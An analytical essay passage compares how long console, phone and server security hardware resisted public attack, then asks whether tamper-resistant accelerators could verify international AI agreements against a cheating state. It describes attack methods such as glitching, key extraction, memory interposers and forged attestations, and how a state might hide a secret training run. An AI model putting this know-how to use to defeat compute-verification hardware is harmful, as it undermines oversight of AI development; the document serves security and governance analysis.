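Public dates also lag behind the attacks, sometimes by years. The clearest case is the Vita. Lu wrote up an attack in September 2012 but did not publish an account of it until *Hacking the PS Vita* (Lu, 2015). He had planned to release it once Sony fixed the flaw or somebody else found another way in. Neither had happened by June 2015, when his was still the only known way to run native code on the console.

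The PlayStation 5 is a less conspicuous example. In November 2021, a year after the console's launch, *A pair of PS5 hacks could be the first steps towards jailbreaking* (The Verge, 2021) reported that fail0verflow claimed to have root keys that decrypted its firmware. At about the same time, Andy Nguyen showed a retail console with its debug settings menu open. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (2021), this menu normally appears only on test units, and enabling it means altering the firmware's values in memory as it runs. A kernel exploit became public eleven months later. It is unclear whether fail0verflow's keys were the ones that leaked in December 2025. If they were, fail0verflow had them about four years before they became public.

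| Attack | Somebody had it by | Published | Public time from launch | Private time from launch, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vita, native code | September 2012 | June 2015 | 3 years 6 months | 9 months |
| Switch, boot ROM | January 2018 | April 2018 | 13 months | 10 months |
| PlayStation 5, kernel | November 2021 | October 2022 | 23 months | 12 months |
| A12, boot ROM | November 2024 (alleged) | June 2026 | 7 years 9 months | 6 years 2 months |

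The A12 date comes from Magnet's complaint against Paradigm Shift. Cellebrite's April 2024 table suggests an earlier date, 5 years and 7 months after launch. Some firms in the trade know of such attacks before others do. Elcomsoft called the release of usbliter8 unexpected and began adapting it only afterwards.

All of these gaps are known because someone eventually disclosed the attack. If a buyer keeps an attack secret permanently, it never enters the table, and the device still appears unbroken. The A14's six years are therefore the time without a published attack, and the 57% calculated above is likewise an estimate about published attacks.

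### Better design

The best evidence that design affected how long hardware held out comes from two Microsoft consoles, which had much the same makers and buyers. The Xbox 360's start-up process resisted public attack for 5 years and 9 months. For the Xbox One, Chen's team removed what had made the Xbox 360's start-up easy to glitch, and the new console's boot ROM lasted more than twice as long.

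Nintendo's GameCube of 2001 held out longer than its security would suggest. Steil's table of hacking times lists it at 12 months, the same as the far better protected Xbox 360. He calls the GameCube's security rather weak and explains that hackers neglected the console until they had finished with the more powerful Xbox.

The number of protections does not fully explain how long a device held out either. *Console Hacking 2010*, fail0verflow's talk on the PlayStation 3 (bushing, marcan et al., 2010), compared 14 protections across the first Xbox, the Wii, the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3. All four consoles had an on-chip boot ROM and used public-key cryptography, and hackers had broken all four. Such a list would not have revealed that Sony reused a random number.

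Comparing revisions of the same product is more useful, because the games and the customers stay the same while the chips change. After Nintendo corrected the Switch's boot ROM, attackers needed a soldered modchip instead of a cable, and it took them about another year to sell one. Apple's A14 blocked a flaw that defeated the A13. These cases show that design makes an attack harder, but not how many years it adds. The comparison is also slightly unfair to older models, because attackers pick the easiest one, as Gaasedelen did when he chose the 2013 Xbox One.

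### Motive and developer mode

Many people who discussed the Xbox One hack said the console held out so long because hardly anyone wanted to break it. In crtasm's Hacker News thread, one commenter wrote that pirates and cheaters could use a PC instead, where most of the same games were available. Another could name only a few exclusives, such as *Halo 5* and a couple of *Forza* games.

Developer mode removed another motive. A third commenter recalls a Microsoft developer explaining that the company had done this on purpose to separate pirates from people who wanted to run home-made programs, so that the two groups would have no reason to work together. This policy matches Steil's theory about Linux on the PlayStation 3. But a user in the same thread complains that the mode limited the available memory, required a government ID, and was not available on consoles that Microsoft had banned.

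Developer mode can't be the whole explanation, because the Xbox One had already gone more than two years without a public break when the mode arrived in 2016. The PlayStation 4, launched in the same month as the Xbox One, had no developer mode and had been broken through kernel exploits by the end of 2017. But it also lacked a hypervisor, so the comparison can't show whether the Xbox One lasted longer because attackers had less motive or because its design was harder to break.

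The PlayStation 3 fits best, since skilled hackers turned on it after Sony withdrew Linux. The Vita fits badly, because hackers worked their way down to its boot code even though it sold poorly and there was little money in pirating its games. *Attacking Hardware AES with DFA* (Lu, 2019) also calls the Vita a commercial failure, and describes a later attack that used glitches against the hardware that handled its keys. Lu's reason, given on yifan.lu, was that Sony had custom-designed everything in the console, from the hardware to the file formats, which suggests that a console that sells poorly can still attract people who like puzzles.

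Demand for Linux also turned out to be smaller than Steil's theory might suggest. According to fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015*, practically the only people who used the group's PlayStation 3 exploits were interested in piracy. The group had got Linux working again, but without a graphics driver it attracted few people who were not already running it. This weakens the theory less than it seems to, because developer mode only has to satisfy the few people able to break the console's security, even though millions of other users may want free games.

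The time to public break is the wait before the successful attacker started (A − L) plus the time the attack then took (F − A). For Gaasedelen's attack, these were about ten years and two years. For the PlayStation 2's security chip, they were about 22 years and four years. On the Switch, people started at once and needed ten months. Most of the longest times in the table therefore consist of waiting for the successful attacker to start.

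Lack of interest doesn't explain all of that wait. Pure Xbox quotes Gaasedelen describing his project as a task "many wrote off as impossible". A design's reputation for being hard to break discourages people from trying, so good design lengthens A − L as well as F − A. The public record can't show how many of the ten years came from each cause, and it doesn't include people who tried and gave up.

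### Installed base, law and rewards

A popular device should attract more attackers and so be hacked sooner. The Wii fits this explanation. It was hacked within a month, and Nintendo had sold 73 million by December 2010, according to bushing and colleagues. About 30 million of those had a vulnerable bootloader, and a million people used the group's Homebrew Channel. The Xbox One does not fit, since it sold in the tens of millions and lasted twelve years. Timing is also a problem, because the first Xbox was hacked when it was a few months old and relatively few people owned one. Hackers may instead respond to how popular they expect a device to become.

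Legal risk varies much less than the times do. The DMCA, the main US law against breaking copy protection, dates from 1998, before any device in the table went on sale, so it can hardly explain why one console lasted 13 months and another 12 years. The host who introduced marcan in *Console Hacking 2016* (marcan, 2016) mentioned the legal challenges that followed the PlayStation 3. marcan called them unfounded and went on to give another talk about hacking consoles. The law probably does more to limit how far an attack spreads. Hearn points out in crtasm's thread that a modchip based on Gaasedelen's work would need a distribution network that the DMCA makes illegal. Consistent with this, a court had usbliter8 taken offline after Magnet sued, but Paradigm Shift had already published it.

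Rewards can encourage people to report flaws to the maker or to sell them to someone else. A maker that pays for flaws may hear about them before the public does, as Sony did when it paid Jordy for the PlayStation 5 hypervisor flaw. Despite Sony's programme, hackers released Relapse two weeks after his report. Sony's $50,000 is much less than the $900,000 or more that the FBI paid for access to one iPhone.

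Offering a reward at launch gives the cleanest measurement of how long a chip resists attack, because it removes most of the wait before people start trying. Raspberry Pi released the RP2350 microcontroller in August 2024 and offered a reward for breaking it at the same time. Stacksmashing and nsr report in *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* that different people had found five attacks by January 2025, so the chip lasted five months at most. A more expensive chip might last much longer, but no console maker has run the same test.

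### Components that several makers share

Several cases involve AMD's security processor. Buhren and colleagues glitched it in server chips in 2021, Vulners lists a similar attack on a newer desktop chip in 2025, and the PlayStation 5 contains a processor of the same family. A commenter on gloxkiqcza's *Sony PS5 ROM keys leaked* (2026) claims that the leaked keys came from a glitch that put this processor into a test mode, where it loads code without checking it. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. tihmstar had given his talk days earlier, and according to the attendee's notes in *39c3*, it covered extracting boot ROMs.

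If the commenter is right, Sony's console was broken partly through research on ordinary PC parts, which are cheaper and easier to experiment on. Something similar happened to the Switch through its Nvidia chip and to the A12 through its Synopsys USB controller.

The Xbox One is an exception. Its security processor also came from AMD, but its boot ROM held out for almost five years after the 2021 attack on AMD's server chips. Microsoft had written that boot ROM itself, which suggests that a shared circuit is less dangerous when the code running on it is different.

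Different versions of one product can also share a key. Sony gave each revision of the PlayStation 4's support chip its own keys for the early start-up programs. However, fail0verflow found that every revision loaded the same rest-mode kernel from the hard drive, so they all had to use the same key for it. The group took that key from the oldest chip and used it in its attack on the newer one.

### Which methods did the work

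Counting the revised Switch separately and each group of iPhone chips with a common flaw once, attackers have publicly defeated ten roots of trust by a known method:

| Method | Cases |
|---|---|
| Errors in code, circuit logic or signatures | PlayStation 3, Switch, A5 to A11, A12 and A13 |
| Glitching | Xbox 360, Vita, revised Switch, Xbox One |
| Tapping a bus | First Xbox |
| Opening the chip | PlayStation 2 |

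Ordinary software errors caused most of the first breaks above the root of trust, including those on the PlayStation 4, PlayStation 5 and Switch 2. Hotz's glitch on the PlayStation 3 is an exception, though it also needed software to exploit the fault.

None of these devices was first broken by an invasive attack. On the PlayStation 2, modchips had bypassed the security chip about 24 years before DiscoStarslayer announced that he had read it out. Invasive work did contribute elsewhere. If Hearn is right, Gaasedelen's glitching attack on the Xbox One relied on electron microscope images of the boot ROM, which someone else had opened the chip to obtain. Cheaper methods worked in nearly every case, so the table contains almost no evidence of how long these chips would hold out against people who routinely open chips.

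## What changes when the attacker is a state with ten years

Hobbyists, academics and small companies carried out most of the public attacks on consoles and phones. A state that signs an agreement on AI and then wants to cheat has far more money and staff. Developers train large AI models on thousands of accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic that AI needs. Some proposals for verifying agreements rely on these accelerators, or on cases around them, to report accurately while the inspected state keeps them in its own data centres.

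### What the proposals ask of the hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes flexHEG, a design that works much like a payment terminal. Each accelerator shares a tamper-responding enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which monitors the accelerator's work and signs statements about it. An attempt to open the enclosure wipes the signing key and can also ruin the accelerator by blowing a large number of tiny fuses in it.

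In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) identify the enclosure as the weak point. They think a state can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though nobody knows what this would cost per device. When they wrote, only four products on sale had the US government's highest rating for tamper resistance. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but their makers publish little about how they work.

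How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what it is for. Petrie and Aarne argue that for verification, the enclosure only has to show reliably that someone has opened it, because a state that wants to look compliant has to hide its tampering. Enforcement is harder, because the hardware has to hold a state to its promises even after the state has openly left the agreement. Such a state no longer cares who notices and could put thousands of experts to work on opening the enclosure, so the enclosure must disable the accelerator before they get in.

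Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND and others, rely less on any one device. They propose six largely independent layers. One consists of security features inside the accelerators, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They want the whole system to work against states determined to hide violations, but they expect that states could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things still to be designed.

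*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks in every chip, each of which checks separately whether the chip still has permission to run. Someone who alters circuits with an ion beam would have to disable all of them. If each alteration succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of disabling 1,000 blocks without a failure is

0.99^1000 ≈ 1 in 23,000

This defence works against an attacker who has to disable the blocks one by one. But the blocks are identical, so they share any design mistakes, and a forged permission that works on one would work on all of them.

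### What a state adds

A state can afford to ruin hundreds more chips than a hobbyist can. Suppose a method for reading the key from an opened chip works on 1 chip in 100. Someone with five chips has a 5% chance of getting at least one key, and someone with 300 has a 95% chance. At an assumed $30,000 per accelerator, 300 would cost $9 million.

A state can also run many tests at once. Suppose that finding the right settings for a glitch takes a million tries at 5 seconds each. On one board that takes

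1,000,000 × 5 = 5,000,000 seconds

or 58 days. A thousand boards finish in 83 minutes. The gain is smaller in practice, because chips of the same model differ slightly and a setting that works on one may need adjusting on the next. Extra boards also do little for the part of the work that consists of understanding the chip. They would have shortened Gaasedelen's search on the Xbox One, but he would still have had to work out what the boot ROM was doing.

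Chen's team ruled out attackers who alter circuits inside the chip because it considered such attacks uneconomic, but state laboratories have the equipment and staff who use it every day. Even in the RP2350 challenge, one entrant used an ion beam.

States can also get help from the companies that make the hardware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an inspected state may help design or manufacture the enclosures, and could ensure that a particular kind of laser attack works on them. Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers as one of the severe problems with security built into chips. Criminals did something similar in 2008, without a state's resources, when they altered supermarket terminals before delivery.

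Perhaps the most important difference is that a state would keep a break secret. It gains from the break only while the inspectors still trust the chips, so the date of publication, P, may never come. It also has ten years to apply better tools, including AI that finds programming errors, to boot code that nobody can change.

### Evidence of state attacks on chips

The Intercept (2015) published documents from the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden about a secret annual conference called the Jamboree. The CIA sponsored it from 2006, the year before the first iPhone. At the 2011 meeting, researchers gave two talks on extracting a key from Apple's A4 chip, which had come out the year before. One team measured the chip's power use and radio emissions, and the other took the chip apart. Every A4 contained the same key, which decrypted Apple's start-up software, and the researchers wanted to search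 that software for flaws. A talk in 2012 covered the A5. Another, in 2010, was about extracting the keys to Microsoft's disk encryption by attacking TPMs, the security chips in many PCs.

According to a classified budget, one project for defeating commercial security products had $35 million in 2012 and more than 200 staff, and aimed to develop new capabilities against 50 products by the end of 2013. The 2012 budget comes to $700,000 per product, less than the FBI reportedly paid to get into one iPhone.

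The documents do not show whether the attacks on Apple's keys worked. The method was at least feasible, since Lisovets and colleagues publicly recovered a different key from the A4 through a side channel in 2021. State-sponsored researchers were discussing the method ten years earlier. But even with a large budget, the intelligence agencies were not always far ahead of hobbyists. According to the abstract of a 2011 talk, they depended heavily on a very small number of flaws in Apple's products, many of them already public.

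Agencies may also get keys without attacking a chip. In February 2015 The Intercept reported, citing a British document from 2010, that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ had broken into Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards. Passages quoted by Statewatch describe agents going through engineers' emails and Facebook accounts to find people with access to the cards' keys.

Gemalto (2015) replied six days later that the operation had "probably happened". It said the intruders had reached only its office networks and so could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. By its account, the agencies mainly intercepted keys in transit between suppliers and phone companies. Gemalto pointed out that only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges counted in the leaked documents came from SIM suppliers, and that it had never sold cards to the Somali company that reportedly lost 300,000 keys. The interception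 had failed in Pakistan, where Gemalto and the phone companies used an encrypted transfer system.

Gemalto had good reason to reassure its customers, and its investigation took only six days. Even if its whole account is right, state agencies tried to get the keys of tamper-resistant chips by attacking the companies that handled copies. The best defence is to have no copies, and an accelerator could generate its own key inside the chip, as Apple's Secure Enclave does.

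A more recent case shows attackers using knowledge of a chip that outsiders did not have. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), of the security company Kaspersky, described an attack on iPhones called Operation Triangulation, whose targets included Kaspersky's own researchers. It arrived as an iMessage attachment, needed no action from the owner, and used four flaws that Apple did not know about. One of the four got past a hardware protection for the most sensitive parts of the operating system's core. The attackers did this by writing to control addresses in the chip that Apple's software never used, and they had to supply a check value calculated from an unpublished table of 256 numbers. (marcan later recognised the calculation as an error-correcting code.)

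The feature was in five generations of Apple's chips, the A12 to the A16. Larin and colleagues searched Apple's firmware and public source code for the addresses the attack used and found no mention of them, so they don't know how the attackers learned of them. Apple may have revealed the feature by accident in an old release, or the attackers may have had help from someone with design documents. Apple blocked the addresses with an update. The case shows a well-funded group using a hardware feature that Apple had not publicly documented, but it doesn't prove what a state did, because nobody has publicly established who the attackers were.

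### Three attacks on server memory in 2025

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption and attestation that cloud companies offer their customers. In each attack, someone puts a small circuit, called an interposer, between a memory module and the rest of the machine.

Researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham built an interposer for the Battering RAM attack for less than 50 euros. The WireTap attack cost under $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Both attacks defeated attestation as well as secrecy (Keysight, 2025). They worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which the newest servers use.

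| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of parts | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Defeated |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Signing key extracted, forged statements accepted |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Signing key extracted, Nvidia's check passed without protection |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the processor's memory encryption, which always produces the same result for the same data at the same address. An attacker who watches the memory cannot read the data but can recognise when the same data is written to that address again.

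That was enough to steal Intel's attestation key. The processor signs with ECDSA, so anyone who learns the random number k behind a signature can calculate the private key, as on the PlayStation 3. The software processes k a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose which entry to fetch from a table in memory. With four-bit groups, for example, the table has 16 entries, and 64 fetches cover all 256 bits of k. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry, then matched each fetch to an entry to recover k. Unlike fail0verflow, they needed only one signature and did not rely on a flaw in the random numbers.

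With the key, the researchers could sign attestations for a machine that had no protection at all. They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia accelerator in a different computer as their own, and ran work outside the protected environment while passing Nvidia's check. A state hiding a training run would want to do much the same.

Earlier researchers had estimated that such a setup would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Microsoft had similarly misjudged how hard it would be to tap the fast connection in the first Xbox.

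*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that the attacker must control the operating system as well as the hardware. This is an obstacle for a thief in someone else's data centre, but a state that runs its own already controls both. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD takes the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can correct the memory encryption in existing processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept attestations only from processors known to be in secure places. Under a treaty, the processors would be in the attacker's own building, so inspectors would have to make that building secure themselves.

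Some attacks on attestation use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one on AMD's Milan server chips, which were then about five years old. Someone who can run code on an outdated version of the security processor's software can extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. Buhren and colleagues had needed a glitch to do this on the same generation of chips. The software attack is worse for a treaty, because an operator could use it on every such chip in a building without opening any of the machines.

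### Whether consoles are a fair comparison

An accelerator's maker could spend far more on protection than console makers, who had to keep prices low. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. On a $30,000 accelerator, 1% to 2% is $300 to $600, 5% is $1,500 and 20% is $6,000. Even $300 is about the price of a whole console. The IBM 4758 supports this argument, since its more expensive enclosure held out against Anderson's group for years.

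So far, however, a higher price has not been enough to protect hardware. Server processors cost much more than consoles, yet researchers defeated their attestation with a few hundred dollars of parts or less. Console makers treated the owner as the attacker, but AMD and Intel did not, so today's data-centre hardware may do worse than the record of consoles suggests.

An accelerator is also harder to enclose well. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so either a very thin protective layer has to fit between the chip and its cooler, or the enclosure must let air or liquid through. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam that blocks any straight path inside and that radio sensors can monitor, but this is still only an idea.

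Lack of interest protected many consoles, but it would not protect an accelerator under a treaty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that existing security components would become a much bigger target if verification depended on them. A state would start work as soon as the chips arrived, or earlier, so the wait before the attack, A − L, would be close to zero. That leaves the working time, F − A, which ranged from about ten months for the Switch to four years for the PlayStation 2's security chip. Those attackers were individuals or small groups. The figures cover only successful attacks, so they make the chips look weaker than they were.

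Another objection is that nobody inspected the consoles, so their owners could drill into a chip at home, whereas a state would have to hide any tampering from inspectors. In Chen's budget, inspection raises c, the cost of attacking each device. It hardly affects D, the cost of developing the attack, because the state can do its research on accelerators it bought before the agreement or obtained abroad.

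Broken accelerators are another source of samples. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta blamed hardware for 78% of the unexpected stops. Not every fault means a dead accelerator, but accelerators will fail regularly in a large data centre. Unless inspectors collected the failed ones, the state could report working accelerators as broken and send them to a laboratory.

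Secure chips may still be useful against a state, because a treaty may need only to detect cheating. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argues that chips designed to show signs of tampering could be secure enough wherever occasional inspections are possible. Inspectors need only find one altered device and prove it was altered, whereas a console maker has to keep an attack from spreading. The enclosure therefore doesn't need to be nearly as strong, but inspectors would still miss attacks that leave no marks, such as fail0verflow's on the Switch. Detection also takes time, and a training run as long as the one Meta reported would be over well before an annual inspection.

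### One forged report or thousands of altered chips

Suppose a state has declared 100,000 accelerators and wants to use 2,000 of them for a secret training run. Two thousand is a realistic number, since the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators in 56 days. To hide the run, the state has to make each of the 2,000 keep sending reports that look innocent.

If every accelerator used the same signing key, as every original Xbox shared one secret, the state would need to extract it only once. If each chip had its own key, the state would have to extract 2,000 keys for 2,000 chips. Inspectors must also check that no key is used to attest for more than one chip. TEE.fail shows that this step is easy to overlook, because the researchers passed Nvidia's check with an attestation from another computer.

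Whether 2,000 keys are a serious obstacle depends on the method. At WireTap's 45 minutes each, the work takes

2,000 × 45 minutes = 1,500 hours

so 20 technicians would finish in less than two working weeks. If each chip needs a week on an ion-beam machine, ten machines would take almost four years, and many of the chips might not survive. Unique keys therefore help a great deal against invasive attacks and very little against cheap ones. Against an attack that uses only software, they help hardly at all.

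A state can cheat in some ways by compromising a single chip. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers test a model for dangerous abilities before wide release. A state with one stolen key could sign a false test result if the agreement allows results from a single chip. Inspectors could require the state to repeat the test on a small cluster that both sides guard. In flexHEG's protocol, a compromised device would also hold the keys its neighbours use to encrypt their data, so the state could read their messages or send false ones in their name.

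### Seals and surprise inspections

If the state has to alter 2,000 enclosures, inspectors can check a random sample. Let f be the share that the state has altered, here 2%, and q the chance that an inspector who examines an altered enclosure notices. The chance of catching at least one in n inspections is

1 − (1 − f·q)^n

| Chance of noticing an altered enclosure (q) | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
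|---|---|
| 100% | 150 |
| 20% | 750 |
| 1% | 15,000 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

A mediocre seal is therefore still useful, because inspectors can compensate by checking more enclosures. Petrie and Aarne propose borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear material. They accept that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but doubt that anyone could do this across a large part of a data centre undetected. This holds as long as every forgery carries some risk of detection. If the state learns to copy the seal perfectly, q falls to zero for all the enclosures at once. Using several kinds of seal makes this less likely.

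Surprise inspections matter most when the cheating needs a device that stays in place, such as an interposer, which a state could quickly remove from its socket before an announced visit. A state that has already copied the keys has nothing to remove, so even a surprise inspection can find only traces of the earlier break-in.

Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement in which unannounced inspections made cheating harder. This is a poor example, since the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after signing it. Their Volkswagen example is better. Dozens of employees helped its cars pass emissions tests they should have failed, and the deception came out after outside researchers measured the exhaust on the road, where the company did not control the conditions.

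### Replacing the chips

Few of the most advanced accelerators may need to last ten years. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation is no longer useful for leading AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. The reason is rapid growth. If total computing power rises by a factor of 2.3 a year, the chips in use today will make up only

1/2.3^10 ≈ 1/4,100

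of the total in ten years. But an agreement to slow AI development might also slow the buying of chips. If the total stopped growing and nobody replaced anything, today's chips would still do all the work in ten years, so the agreement would have to schedule their replacement.

At the rough rate for console and phone boot ROMs, one public break every 15 years, chips that stay in use for ten years would spend an average of 2.7 of those years with their security broken. Replacing them all after five years would cut this to 1.5 years. The chance of at least one break during the decade would stay at 49%, because attackers can break the new chips too. But replacement limits how long a break lasts, even if the inspectors never learn of it. The payment industry's expiry dates work on the same principle.

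A state would probably break chips faster than this rate suggests. The calculation also assumes each generation starts afresh, which is wrong if new accelerators inherit old boot code, as Apple's chips inherited the code with the checkm8 flaw. Every delivery gives the state a chance to substitute or alter chips before the inspectors seal them.

### Evidence that does not come from the chip

A power meter is much simpler than an accelerator, and inspectors can bring their own. At 1,200 watts each, 2,000 accelerators draw 2.4 megawatts. If their signed reports describe them as idle, the meter reading contradicts the reports, even if the state has the signing keys. The state could avoid this by reporting a permitted job that uses the same power. Baker and colleagues therefore combine sensors with checks that the declared work can be reproduced by running parts of it again on trusted computers.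 They list the methods for this among the unsolved problems.

Inspectors may also learn of an attack from the people involved, and a large operation involves more of them. If each participant has a 1% chance of telling the inspectors, which is a guess, a team of 10 has a 10% chance of exposure and a team of 200 has an 87% chance. This favours attacks that need only one chip and a small laboratory over those that alter thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowers are, because that depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are. A state can try to reduce the risk by choosing loyal people and threatening the rest.

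The American work on Apple's chips became public because one insider took the documents, but not until nine years after the CIA sponsored its first conference.
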